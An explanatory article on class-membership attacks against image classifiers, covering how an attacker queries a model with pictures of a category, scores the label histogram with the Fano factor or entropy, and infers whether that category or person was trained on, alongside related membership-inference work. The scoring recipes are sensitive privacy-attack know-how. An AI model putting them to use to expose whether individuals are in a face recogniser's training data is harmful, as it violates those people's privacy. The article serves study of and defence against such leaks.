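# Class-membership attacks on image classifiers: inferring whether a category of images was in the training set

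## What the attack asks, and how it differs from asking about one image

An attacker uses a class-membership attack to find out whether an image classifier was trained on pictures of a particular category, such as one person's face or one type of object. The attacker cannot see the training pictures, so they collect their own pictures of the category, run them through the classifier and compare its answers. The classifier probably learned the category if nearly all the pictures get the same answer, and probably did not if the answers vary widely.

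Sharma and Chen (2019) named the attack and ran the first tests of it in *Disguised-Nets*. Their main interest was a defence that disguises images before sending them to a cloud provider, and they included the attack as one of two threats that such a defence has to withstand.

### Classifiers, labels and black boxes

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category, or class, from a fixed list. To build one, a developer gathers a training set of example pictures, each labeled with its class, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers on those examples mostly match the labels. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic and can have millions of weights.

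For every picture, the network outputs a confidence vector, which contains one probability for each label. The probabilities add up to 1, and the label with the highest probability is the predicted label. There is normally no label for "none of these", so a ten-label network still spreads its probability over the ten labels when a picture fits none of them. An attacker therefore gets a prediction for any picture.

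Developers judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, which contains pictures they kept out of training but drew from the same categories as the training pictures. A network that does well on the test set generalises. If it does much better on the training pictures, it has overfitted by learning details of individual examples that do not carry over to new ones. The difference between the two accuracies is the generalisation gap.

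The target model is the model whose training data the attacker wants to learn about. Black-box access means the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the weights or the training data. Some black boxes return the whole confidence vector and others only the top label. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *SoK*, a survey that puts privacy attacks on machine learning into one notation. Top labels are enough for a class-membership attack, which makes it easy to try.

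### The 2019 definition

Training a deep network takes expensive hardware, so many data owners rent it. They upload their images to a cloud provider, train the model there, and then either download it or leave it there and send it new images to classify. The provider, or anyone who breaks into its machines, then has both the images and the model. Sharma and Chen assume an "honest-but-curious" adversary, a security term for someone who runs the service as agreed but studies everything that passes through it.

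Such an adversary's easiest option is to open the images and look. If the owner prevents that, the model may still accept ordinary pictures and return labels. The adversary can give it any pictures they like, even without knowing what the owner uploaded, so they would next try a class-membership attack.

The model has a set of output labels C. The attacker has m images, t1 to tm, all of one candidate class c, and has to decide whether c is in C from the distribution of labels the model predicts for them. Suppose a face recogniser was trained on ten people. Given fifty new photographs of one of the ten (a trained class, or "in-training" class in the paper's wording), it should mostly predict that person's label. Given fifty photographs of a stranger (an untrained or "out-training" class), it should predict a mixture of labels. The histogram of predicted labels has one tall bar for the trained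 class and is flatter for the untrained class. Sharma and Chen measured this shape with the Fano factor, the variance of the label counts divided by their mean.

The definition combines two claims, that c is among the output labels and that the training set contained images of c. Usually both are true or both are false, but not always. A classifier with a label for dogs may well have been trained on beagles, although "beagle" is nowhere in C. Fifty beagle pictures will produce a tall bar over the dog label, and they would probably do so even if every dog in the training set had been a spaniel. Sharma and Chen allow for something like this when they write that a pointy histogram suggests the candidate class "or a closely related class", and this ambiguity causes much of the attack's difficulty.

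### When the answer is not already public

The definition also says that the output labels are "known", which can only mean that the attacker knows what the outputs look like, not which classes they stand for. Otherwise the attack would be pointless. Anyone who downloads a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet benchmark can also download the list of its thousand categories, and learns nothing by proving with fifty photographs that it trained on one of them. In the scheme Sharma and Chen propose, the owner maps the labels to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and does not reveal which number stands for which class.

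In that situation, a successful attack reveals slightly more than a yes or no. The tall bar is over one number, so an attacker who learns that a person is in the recogniser also learns that person's number, say 7, and can interpret every later output of 7 as that person.

Face recognisers are the natural targets because each class is a person. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can query a recogniser but doesn't know the names of the people it recognises. The paper lists criminal identification, video surveillance and access control among the uses of such systems. For some of these uses, the list of people is itself secret. Someone who has a few photographs of a colleague and can query a police recogniser could test whether the colleague's face is in it. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership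 Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) explains more generally that when a data set comes from a sensitive context, such as an addiction treatment programme, revealing that someone is in it can violate their privacy even if their record contains nothing sensitive.

When the classes are things rather than people, the attack mostly harms the model's owner. For example, a company might be developing a skin-lesion classifier and keeping its output codes private. A competitor with pictures of a rare condition could learn whether the product will cover it, which would leak commercial information but not harm any patient. Sharma and Chen also suggest running the test on each class of an existing data set to judge whether the owner trained on some or all of it.

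A class-membership attack can expose a person or only a product plan, depending on what the class represents. Membership inference, a similar but better-known attack, always concerns a particular record.

### The same question about one image

In membership inference, the attacker has one record, such as a photograph or a patient's file, and wants to know whether that exact record was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the attack for classifiers that an outsider can only query. The paper gives a medical example of the harm. If developers trained a model on the records of people with a certain disease, knowing that a patient's record was in the training set can reveal that the patient has the disease.

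Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote the attack out as a guessing game between the attacker and a referee:

1. The referee draws a training set S of n records from some distribution D, and trains a model on it.
2. The referee flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the referee picks a record z at random from S. On tails, the referee draws a fresh z from D.
4. The attacker receives z and access to the model, and also knows n and D. They guess which way the coin fell.

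The score is the membership advantage, which is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1. An attacker who guesses blindly scores 0, and one who is always right scores 1. The advantage also equals the true positive rate (the share of members that the attacker calls members) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members that the attacker calls members).

Sharma and Chen did not write their attack as a game, but it goes into the same form without much trouble:

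1. The referee picks a candidate class c and, say, nine other classes, then flips a fair coin.
2. On heads, the referee builds a training set from images of c and the nine others. On tails, a substitute class takes the place of c.
3. The referee trains a model and replaces the label names with numbers in random order.
4. The referee draws m new images of c, none of them from the training set, and hands them to the attacker along with black-box access to the model.
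5. The attacker guesses which way the coin fell.

The game uses a substitute class because a classifier's output reveals how many labels it has. If the referee left c out, an attacker who knew that the owner had planned for ten classes could count nine outputs and win without looking at the predictions. Games about single records do not have this problem because, as Salem and colleagues note, a model does not leak the size of its training set.

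In the single-image game, z comes from the same distribution whether it is a training image or a new one. Both could be photographs of cats, so the attacker can win only if the model responds differently to the one it was trained on. In the class game, the attacker's images are new in both cases, and the cases differ in whether the model ever learned the category. Sharma and Chen describe the two targets as "exact data points" and "a certain kind or category".

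### Overfitting and generalisation

Membership inference mostly works because models behave differently on data they trained on. Yeom and colleagues made the connection exact for one very simple attack. Let the model's loss on a record measure how wrong it is, and suppose the loss never exceeds some constant B. The attacker computes the loss on z and answers "not a member" with probability loss/B. On fresh records they give this answer with a probability equal to the average fresh loss divided by B, and on training records with a probability equal to the average training loss divided by B. The advantage is the difference between the two:

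advantage = (average loss on fresh records − average loss on training records) / B

If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, B is 1. The attack then predicts that z is a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, and its advantage equals the generalisation gap.

In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) trained networks of one design on 30,000 small photographs from the CIFAR benchmark. Without any precautions, a network reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 76.55% on test images. By the formula, the simple attack would have an advantage of about 0.23 and guess right about 62% of the time. The researchers then added data augmentation, which makes random changes such as crops and mirror images so that a network never processes exactly the same picture twice. With all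 their techniques together, training accuracy was 94.94% and test accuracy 89.15%. The simple attack would then be right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

Rahmani and colleagues ran a much stronger attack, the Likelihood-Ratio Attack, or LiRA. An attacker using LiRA trains many other models, some with the image and some without it, and checks which group the target model's confidence on that image resembles more. The researchers set the threshold so that LiRA would wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members as members. At that setting, it identified 19.56% of the members of the unprotected network's training set and 0.18% of the other network's. Blind guessing would identify 0.1%. The network that leaked less was also the better classifier by more than 12 points.

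The gap only partly predicts how well an attack succeeds. Rahmani and colleagues attacked over a thousand models and found that the success rate varied up to tenfold among models with the same gap, with the more accurate models somewhat more exposed. Yeom and colleagues also proved that a model can leak membership without overfitting. Their proof uses a malicious training algorithm that plants extra behaviour in the model, which an accomplice with the right keys can later read. An owner who trains honestly need not worry about that particular construction.

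How do single-image attacks stand now? Fairly badly, if one asks them to work on models that somebody would deploy. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 61 pairings of an attack with a data set. In 37 of these the original researchers had reported enough to measure overfitting, and in 27 of the 37 the target model had a generalisation gap of more than ten points. The reviewers then asked how often a positive result would be right if only one candidate in ten were really a member, instead of the one in two that most experiments assume. The formula for this share, the precision, is:

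precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of candidates that are members, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. The original attack by Shokri and colleagues had a precision of 97% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, when half the candidates were members. When one in ten were members, its precision dropped to 78%. Only 16 of the 61 pairings kept a precision of 95% or more. No attack in the review was both reliable and practical to run against a model that was competitive and not overfitted.

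The 95% bar is strict, and the reviewers concede that a less certain result may still give an investigator a lead. But other recent work reaches a similar conclusion. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that ordinary precautions against overfitting weakened LiRA considerably, and that at the strictest thresholds the set of images it flagged changed a lot from one training run to the next. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, report some results more favourable to the attacker. Against a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the best attack was right about 82% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, compared with 66% on the ten-class CIFAR-10. When they took a network already trained on ImageNet and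 trained it further on CIFAR-100, most attacks fell close to chance, although one still reached 73%. Overfitted models are therefore still much easier to attack than well-trained ones.

Good training should have the opposite effect on the class attack and make it easier. Of the two networks from Rahmani and colleagues, the unprotected one correctly labels, on average, about 77 of every 100 new images from a trained class, and the augmented one about 89. Nobody ran a class-membership attack on them, but the tall bar that such an attack looks for would be taller in the augmented network, which nearly defeated LiRA. An accurate network with no generalisation gap would give the class attacker the clearest possible histogram, even though Yeom's simple attacker would learn nothing from it.

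Sharma and Chen apply similar reasoning to differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much a model learns from any single record. They argue, but did not test, that a model trained this way remains vulnerable to the class attack unless the noise makes it so inaccurate that trained and untrained classes look alike, which would also make it of little use to its owner.

It is debatable whether an attack that relies on generalisation should count as a privacy leak. Shokri and colleagues point out that any valid model makes accurate predictions about people outside its training set, and that its creator cannot prevent this. They therefore set such inferences aside and measured only what a model reveals about its training members beyond what it reveals about everyone else. The class attack is hard to place under this distinction because it uses generalisation to infer something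 about the owner's data, namely which categories the owner chose to include. In a face recogniser, the "population" over which the model generalises is one person's face, so the attack arguably does leak something about that person in particular.

The expectation that better models leak more is also based only on the trained classes. The attack depends on the model giving most images of a trained class the same label and not doing so for an untrained class. A model's accuracy on the classes it was trained on is weak evidence of how it labels images from other classes.

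The class attack also produces mostly false positives when few of the people tested are in the training set. Suppose an excellent attack flags 99% of the people a recogniser was trained on and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If it is run on 100,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training set, it flags 99 of them and 999 others, so about nine in ten of the people it flags were not in the training set. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect one particular person is in a much better position than one who tests many people without prior suspicion.

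### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks also ask about something larger than a single record, and the names are easy to mix up.

| Attack | What the attacker wants to know | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | Did the model train on this category at all? | New images of the category |
| Membership inference | Did it train on this exact image? | The image itself |
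| Property inference | What are the overall statistics of the training data? | Rival guesses about those statistics |
| Subject-level inference | Did it train on anything from this person? | Samples of the person's data, not necessarily the ones used |
| Class attribute inference | What is the person behind output 7 like? | An output number and edited pictures of other people |

Property inference attacks try to learn a proportion or circumstance of the training data, such as the share of women in it or the testing environment used to generate a malware detector's samples. Salem and colleagues define property inference as a game in which the referee trains a model on one of two distributions and the attacker guesses which. If only one of the distributions includes class c, this is the class-membership game, so the class attack is formally a special case of property inference. The two differ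 mainly in method. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the leading property inference attacks require the attacker to train comparison models. A basic class attack requires only a set of images and a count of the labels the classifier gives them.

Suri and colleagues study subject-level inference. They object that membership inference assumes an attacker who holds the exact training records, whereas a real attacker is more likely to have other photographs of the person. A class attacker is in the same position, and in a face recogniser, where every person is a class, the two questions are the same. They differ in a handwriting recogniser, where the classes are letters and digits, which are not secret, and the subjects are the people who wrote them. The attacks also differ. Suri and colleagues compare the model's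 loss on each sample with a threshold, and computing the loss requires the correct label. A class attacker facing numbered outputs does not know the correct label, and there may not be one, so they can only check whether the model's answers agree with each other.

Class attribute inference starts from an output known to exist, such as number 7, and tries to roughly describe the person behind it, whereas a class-membership attack starts from a person and looks for their output. Struppek and colleagues take photographs of unrelated people and use an image generator to vary one trait, for example giving the same face black, brown, blond or grey hair. The version that raises the score for number 7 suggests the hair colour of the person in the training data. They inferred gender and racial appearance in the same way. The attack requires the model's raw scores, so an interface that returns only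 labels would block it as they designed it.

Two more recent papers use nearly the same name as Sharma and Chen for different questions about unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) introduces a "Class Membership Inference Attack" to check whether a model has properly unlearned a class. In *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025), "class membership privacy" concerns whether a model ever unlearned a given class, which presupposes that the class was once in the training data.

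## Turning predicted labels into a score: the Fano factor and entropy

An attacker can usually see which of two label histograms has the taller bar, but needs a number to compare dozens of categories or set a cut-off between trained and untrained ones. Sharma and Chen suggest two measures, the Fano factor and entropy, but give a formula only for the Fano factor. The attacker can calculate either from the predicted labels alone.

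### Computing the Fano factor

The calculation has five steps:

1. Submit n images of the candidate class and write down the label the model predicts for each.
2. Count how many images received each of the model's k labels. The count for label j is nⱼ. Labels that no image received stay in the list with a count of 0.
3. Take the mean of the k counts. They always add up to n, so the mean is n/k.
4. Take the variance of the counts: subtract the mean from each count, square the result, add up the k squares and divide by k.
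5. Divide the variance by the mean.

Suppose the recogniser trained on ten people is given fifty new photographs of one of them, and it assigns 46 photographs to label 7 and one photograph to each of four other labels. The mean count per label is 5. The squared differences from the mean are 41² for label 7, 4² for each of the four labels with one photograph and 5² for each of the five empty labels, which add up to 1870. The variance is 187 and the Fano factor is 37.4.

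For a stranger, the counts might be 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The mean is still 5, but the variance is only 11.6, and the Fano factor is 2.32.

Step 4 can give scores that differ from published ones, because some statistical software divides by k − 1 instead of k by default. This raises every score by a factor of k/(k − 1), an 11% increase with ten labels. That is enough to distort a comparison between two papers, but it doesn't affect comparisons within one experiment.

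### Where the measure comes from

A fast charged particle passing through a gas knocks electrons off the molecules, leaving pairs of ions. Physicists count the pairs to estimate the particle's energy. In *Ionization Yield of Radiations. II. The Fluctuations of the Number of Ions* (1947), Ugo Fano worked out how accurate this estimate can be, given that the count varies even between particles that lose the same energy. He wrote the variance of the count as F times its expected value. F would be 1 if the count followed a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate, but Fano estimated that it is generally between a third and a half. If particles of some energy produce 1000 ion pairs on average and F is 0.4, the standard deviation is 20 pairs, compared with about 32 for a Poisson count.

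Neuroscientists later adopted the ratio to describe how irregularly nerve cells fire. They present the same stimulus many times, count a cell's impulses in a fixed time window on each trial, and divide the variance of those counts by their mean. Statisticians already called this quantity the index of dispersion, but Fano's name prevailed (Rajdl, Lansky and Kostal, 2020, *Fano Factor*).

In both fields, researchers measure one count over and over. A class attacker instead has k counts, one for each label, from a single batch of n images. The mean count is informative in neuroscience, but here it is always n/k, which the attacker already knows. A high Fano factor indicates that a nerve cell fires erratically, but that a classifier consistently gives the same answer.

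The attack is closer to an old use of the index of dispersion in ecology. To find out whether a plant grows in clumps, a botanist divides a field into equal squares, counts the plants in each and computes the variance-to-mean ratio of the counts. A ratio well above 1 suggests clumping. In the attack, the labels correspond to the squares and the images to the plants.

The Fano factor, which uses the variance of label counts, is unrelated to Fano's inequality, which also appears in papers on membership inference. The inequality is due to Ugo's brother Robert, an information theorist. It relates the probability of wrongly guessing a message X from a noisy signal Y to the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility to Membership Inference* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2020) extends it to an attacker who tries to tell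 which records were in a training set, and derives a lower bound on the probability that the attacker makes more than a given number of mistakes. The bound falls as the model's outputs carry more information about its training data.

### A shorter formula

The five steps reduce to one line. Let pⱼ be the share of the images that received label j, so that pⱼ = nⱼ/n. Multiplying out the squares in step 4 gives

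Σ(nⱼ − n/k)² = Σnⱼ² − n²/k

where Σ means "add up over all k labels". To get the Fano factor, one divides this by k (for the variance) and then by n/k (the mean), which is the same as dividing by n. So

F = (Σnⱼ² − n²/k) / n = n(Σpⱼ² − 1/k)

For the photographs of the trained person, Σpⱼ² is 0.92² + 4 × 0.02², or 0.848. Subtracting 0.1 and multiplying by 50 gives 37.4, as before.

The formula depends on the shape of the histogram only through Σpⱼ². Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed this sum as a measure of how concentrated a population is in a few groups. Ecologists now call it Simpson's index, and economists use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Simpson pointed out that it is the probability that two individuals, picked independently and at random, belong to the same group. In the attack, it is the probability that two randomly picked images of the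 candidate class have the same predicted label.

Simpson's index runs from 1/k, when all labels are equally common, to 1, when every image has the same label. The Fano factor therefore runs from 0 to n(1 − 1/k). With n = 1000 images and k = 10 labels, the maximum is 900, and an even split over two labels gives a Fano factor of 1000 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 400.

A trained class will usually have one tall bar and some stray predictions. If a share q of the images goes to one label and the rest spread evenly over the others, the formula becomes

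F = n(kq − 1)² / (k(k − 1))

With 1000 images, ten labels and q = 0.96, the Fano factor is about 822. The 4% of stray images lower it from 900 by 78, or nearly 9%, mainly because the formula squares the term that contains q.

The attacker may not know k if the interface returns only the top label, because some labels may never appear. But k enters the formula only through the term n/k, so a small error in k changes the score only slightly. An attacker who thought the ten-person recogniser had twelve labels would compute 38.2 for the trained person instead of 37.4.

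### The comparison with random labels

Statisticians test whether a die is fair by throwing it n times and computing the chi-squared statistic. They take the squared difference between each face's count and the expected count, divide by the expected count, and add up the results:

χ² = Σ(nⱼ − n/k)² / (n/k)

This statistic is exactly k times the Fano factor. It averages k − 1 for a fair k-sided die, so a model that assigned labels evenly at random would have an average Fano factor of (k − 1)/k, regardless of the number of images. For ten labels, that average is 0.9, and the Fano factor would exceed 1.7 in only about one run in twenty.

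A chi-squared test can only rule out random, even labelling, so a Fano factor well above 1.7 doesn't prove that the model trained on the class. Classifiers don't label unfamiliar pictures at random. A face recogniser, for example, will give a bearded stranger the labels of bearded people more often than the others. The model never trained on the stranger in the example above, who still scored 2.32. That is a chi-squared value of 23.2, and a fair ten-sided die would produce a value that high less than one time in a hundred.

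The test becomes even less useful with more images. If the model gives only 30% of 1000 images one label and spreads the rest evenly over the other labels, the Fano factor is about 44, and the chi-squared test would reject random labelling with near certainty. The attacker needs to know what scores untrained classes get from this kind of model, and cannot calculate them from a formula.

### Entropy of the label histogram

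Shannon entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. For a label histogram it is

H = −Σpⱼ log₂ pⱼ

and labels with no images add nothing to the sum. The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when all images have the same label and log₂ k when the labels are equally common, which is 3.32 bits for ten labels. A trained class should therefore have low entropy and a high Fano factor. The table gives both measures for 1000 images and ten labels.

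| Predicted labels | Σpⱼ² | Fano factor | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1000 on one label | 1 | 900 | 0 |
| 960 on one label, the rest spread evenly | 0.922 | 822 | 0.37 |
| 730 on one label, 30 on each of the others | 0.541 | 441 | 1.70 |
| 500 on each of two labels | 0.500 | 400 | 1.00 |
| Evenly random labels (typical values) | 0.101 | 0.9 | 3.32 |

The two measures give opposite rankings for the third and fourth rows. By the Fano factor, 730 images on one label is more concentrated than an even split over two, but by entropy the even split is much more concentrated.

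This is because entropy gives much more weight to small bars than the Fano factor does. In the second row, the nine short bars contain 4% of the images. They account for about 0.31 of the 0.37 bits of entropy, but only about one part in 5000 of Σpⱼ². An attacker who uses entropy is therefore largely measuring how widely the stray predictions scatter. Stray predictions affect the Fano factor mainly by making the tall bar shorter.

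Rényi entropy is a family of measures that includes both approaches. Each measure has an order, and common labels count more as the order increases. Shannon entropy has order 1. Order 2 is −log Σpⱼ², so for a fixed n and k it ranks histograms exactly as the Fano factor does. As the order goes to infinity, only the share of the most common label matters. An attacker could use that share directly as the score, often with little loss.

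Neither Σpⱼ² nor the Shannon entropy determines the other. *Uncertainty relations in terms of generalized entropies derived from information diagrams* (2023), a paper on quantum measurement, plots each possible distribution as a point, with Σpⱼ² on one axis and entropy on the other, and the points fill an area between two curves. With ten labels and Σpⱼ² equal to 0.5, the Fano factor is 400, but the entropy can be anywhere from 1 bit to 1.83 bits. The minimum comes from an even split over two labels, and the maximum from a histogram with 70% of the images on one label and the rest spread evenly over the other nine.

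Which measure suits the attack better depends on how the model makes its mistakes. If the histogram with 730 images on one label comes from a trained class that the model has learned only moderately well, and the even split comes from an untrained class that resembles two trained ones, the Fano factor ranks them correctly and entropy doesn't. Cases where entropy does better are also easy to find. Suppose a model trained on cats and dogs often confuses them, labeling 600 cat pictures as cats and 400 as dogs. These counts have a Fano factor of 420 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. If an untrained class produced the histogram with 730 images on one label, the Fano factor would wrongly rank it above the cats, while entropy would rank the cats first.

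Both measures can also miss a class that is in the training set if the attacker's candidate class is broader than the model's labels, because the images will split between several bars. A thousand pictures of "vehicles", half of them cars and half trucks, would have a Fano factor of about 400 on a model that trained on both and labels them perfectly. The attacker would do better to test cars and trucks separately. The neuroscience study *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task* took a similar precaution. It sorted the trials into nine stimulus conditions before computing Fano factors, because differences between the average responses would otherwise have inflated the variance.

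### Comparing classes of different sizes

The Fano factor is proportional to n, which makes raw scores hard to compare when n differs. Sharma and Chen's experiments used the object benchmark CIFAR-10, which has 1000 test images for each of its ten classes, and face data with 150 test images of twelve people, or about 12 images each.

If a face recogniser with twelve labels gives all 12 photographs of a person the same label, the Fano factor is 12 × (1 − 1/12) = 11, the maximum for 12 photographs and twelve labels. An object classifier with ten labels that gives one label to 20% of 1000 images and each of the others to about 9% also has a Fano factor of about 11. The same raw score can therefore come from a perfect result on a small class or an almost flat histogram on a large one. Even within a single data set, a person with 30 test photographs would tend to outscore a person with 10 whom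 the model recognises equally well.

Rajdl and colleagues describe a related mistake in neuroscience. The Fano factor in a fixed time window usually changes with a nerve cell's firing rate, even if nothing else about the cell's behaviour does, but many researchers treat it as independent of the rate because the formula divides by the mean. Their solution is to adjust the length of the window so that each cell is expected to fire the same number of times in it. A class attacker can do the equivalent by using the same number of images for every category. This works but discards most of the images in the larger classes.

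The alternative is to divide the Fano factor by its maximum, n(1 − 1/k). The number of images then cancels out, leaving what may be called the normalised concentration:

C = (Σpⱼ² − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

C is 0 when the images are spread evenly over the labels and 1 when they all have the same label. The 12 photographs with one shared label now have a C of 1, and the nearly flat histogram of 1000 images has a C of about 0.01. C is 0.83 for the fifty photographs of the trained person and 0.05 for those of the stranger. In the table above, C is 0.91 for the histogram with 960 images on one label and 0.44 for the even split over two labels.

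For a histogram with one tall bar and evenly spread strays, C has a particularly simple form:

C = ((q − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k))²

This connects the attack to a model's accuracy, since q for a trained class is the share of new images that the model labels correctly. Rahmani and colleagues' two CIFAR networks correctly labeled about 77% and 89% of new images. If a ten-label model had these accuracies on a class, C for that class would be at least 0.55 and 0.77, respectively. C would be higher if the errors fell mostly on one or two labels instead of spreading out.

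Dividing by the maximum gives the scale the same endpoints for every model, but scores between them still depend on the number of labels. If 80% of the images go to one label and the rest are spread evenly over the others, C is 0.36 with two labels, 0.60 with ten and 0.64 with a thousand. A cut-off that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another with far fewer labels.

### Small samples

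Normalising doesn't fully solve the problem of small classes. If a model assigned labels evenly at random, C should ideally be 0, but chance alone makes some bars taller than others. The average C under random labelling is exactly 1/n, which is a negligible 0.001 for 1000 images but 0.083 for 12. More generally, if C is the value the attacker would get from an unlimited supply of images, the average result from n images is

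C + (1 − C)/n

The bias is always upward, so it makes small classes look more trained than they are. Tiffeau-Mayer (2023), in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, warns ecologists against the same error, calling estimates that simply insert the observed shares into Σpⱼ² "severely biased in small samples". Simpson had already given the correction in 1949. Instead of Σpⱼ², one computes

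Σnⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

This is the share of all pairs of different images in the sample that have the same label. It leaves out the comparison of each image with itself, which always counts as a match and causes the bias. An attacker who has already computed C can get the corrected value from (nC − 1)/(n − 1). For the stranger's fifty photographs, the correction lowers C from 0.052 to 0.032. The corrected value can be slightly negative for a very flat histogram, which means the sample had fewer matching pairs than an even spread would produce on average.

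Shannon entropy has a similar bias, since small samples make the spread look less even than it is, but no formula removes it completely. The average of any statistic over random samples of n images is a polynomial in the true shares. An exact correction exists for Σpⱼ² because it is a polynomial, but not for entropy, which contains logarithms. This is a fairly good reason to prefer the Fano factor's family of measures when images are scarce.

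Even an unbiased score can be far from the true value in a single test. Suppose a model with twelve labels gives 70% of a person's photographs one label and spreads the rest evenly, so that the true C is 0.45. Simpson's formula for the variance gives the corrected score a standard deviation of about 0.20 with 12 photographs and about 0.02 with 1000. Two people whom the model recognises equally well could therefore easily score 0.25 and 0.65 from 12 photographs each.

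The attacker doesn't know the true shares and has to estimate this uncertainty from the same few images. Tiffeau-Mayer derived an unbiased formula for this and compared it with the older method used in a popular software package. One comparison used counts of 30 plant species at 20 sites on a Dutch island, with 15 to 48 counts per site. As in the face data, there were about as many categories as observations. The error bars did not overlap for 44% of the pairs of sites with the unbiased formula, but for only 29% with the older method, which overestimates the uncertainty. An attacker who used the older method would therefore fail to separate some classes that the data can distinguish.

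All these formulas assume that the images are independent draws from the category. Fifty frames from one video of a person are closer to one photograph than to fifty independent ones, because whatever causes the model to misclassify one frame will probably cause the same error in the rest. That alone may produce one tall bar in the histogram. An attacker with few sources of pictures should therefore use the number of sources as the sample size, rather than the number of files.

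### What confidence vectors would add

A label histogram counts each image's top label equally, however unsure the model was. Suppose a ten-label model gives each of 100 images a probability of 0.28 for label 3 and 0.08 for each other label. Label 3 is the top label every time, so the normalised concentration is 1, the same as if the model had been certain of label 3 for every image.

An attacker who can see the confidence vectors could average them and use the averages as the shares pⱼ, which would lower C from 1 to 0.04 in this example. Sharma and Chen may have done something similar. Their formula counts labels, but they describe their experiments using Fano factors of the "prediction output probabilities". Anyone reproducing their scores would have to try both versions. The averaged version also needs its own correction for small samples, because Simpson's formula is for whole votes.

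Averaging helps only if the model is less confident about classes it wasn't trained on. If it gives a stranger's photographs probabilities close to 1, the averages will hardly differ from the label counts, and the attacker gains almost nothing by using them.

A later attack, adaptive domain inference, uses the entropy of a single confidence vector, which measures how uncertain the model is about one picture rather than how its predicted labels are spread across pictures. A model could label each of 100 pictures with near certainty and still spread them evenly over ten labels. Every vector would have an entropy close to 0, while the histogram would have the maximum of 3.32 bits. In the earlier example, where label 3 is always the top label with a probability of 0.28, each vector has an entropy of about 3.1 bits and the histogram has an entropy of 0.

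## The first experiments on digits, objects and faces

Sharma and Chen tested the attack on networks they had trained themselves, so they knew whether each class had been in the training set. They used four public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing, both as greyscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles, each 32 × 32 pixels. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains news photographs of well-known people, of whom the researchers used twelve.

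| Collection | Classes | Training images | Test images | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | Simple network | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 types of clothing | 60,000 | 10,000 | None reported | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 types of object | 50,000 | 10,000 | ResNet | 93.4% |
| LFW subset | 12 people | 1,400 | 150 | ResNet | 94.3% |

ResNet is a much deeper design that was already a standard choice for image recognition. The researchers ran each experiment five times, and accuracy varied by about 0.2 percentage points for digits and objects and by 2 points for faces. All three networks were accurate enough that new images of a trained class should produce a tall bar in the label histogram.

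### One class at a time

After training, the researchers sorted the pictures by class, gave the network one class at a time and computed a Fano factor for each class. For the digit network, the ten digits were the trained classes and the ten types of clothing were the untrained ones. The instructions that Sharma and Chen published with their code describe the same procedure. One script splits the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test sets by class, and another runs the classes through the digit network and saves its predictions.

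The pairing for the colour pictures is less clear. The researchers shrank the LFW photographs to the size of CIFAR-10 pictures "for assessing the class-membership attack", which they would have had to do to show faces to the object network. They also plotted the results in two panels, although they had trained three kinds of network. Most likely, they tested the digit network with clothing and the object network with faces.

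In ordinary networks, the trained classes had higher Fano factors than the untrained ones (p ≤ 0.001). The difference disappeared in networks trained on disguised images. Sharma and Chen concluded that unprotected models are "extremely vulnerable" to the attack.

The paper's text gives p-values but no Fano factors. The formula for a histogram with one tall bar and the remaining images spread evenly gives rough estimates for the trained classes. With 1000 test images per class, a typical digit would have a Fano factor of about 835 and a typical CIFAR-10 object about 773, out of a possible 900. Accuracy can't be used to estimate the Fano factors of the untrained classes.

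### What the p-value measures

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if trained and untrained classes had the same distribution of scores. A small p-value is good evidence that the two groups differ on average. But an attacker has a single class and wants to know how often the attack gets a single class wrong, and that error rate can be much larger than the p-value.

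The paper does not name the test that produced its p-value. Suppose it was a t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, on ten trained and ten untrained classes. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a p-value of 0.001 requires the averages to be about 1.75 standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is then halfway between the averages, and about 19% of the classes in each group would fall on the wrong side of it. If the researchers counted the five runs separately, giving each group 50 scores, a gap of only 0.68 standard deviations would give the same p-value, and about 37% of the classes would fall on the wrong side.

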